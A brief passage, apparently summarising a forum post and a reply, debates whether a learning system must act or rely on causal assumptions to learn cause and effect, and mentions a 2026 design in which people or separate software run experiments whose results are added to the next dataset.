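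The post also argues that to learn what causes what, a system must either act or make causal assumptions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The original poster was not persuaded and said such a system would merely index human knowledge. In the 2026 design, people or separate software can run experiments and add the results to the next dataset.
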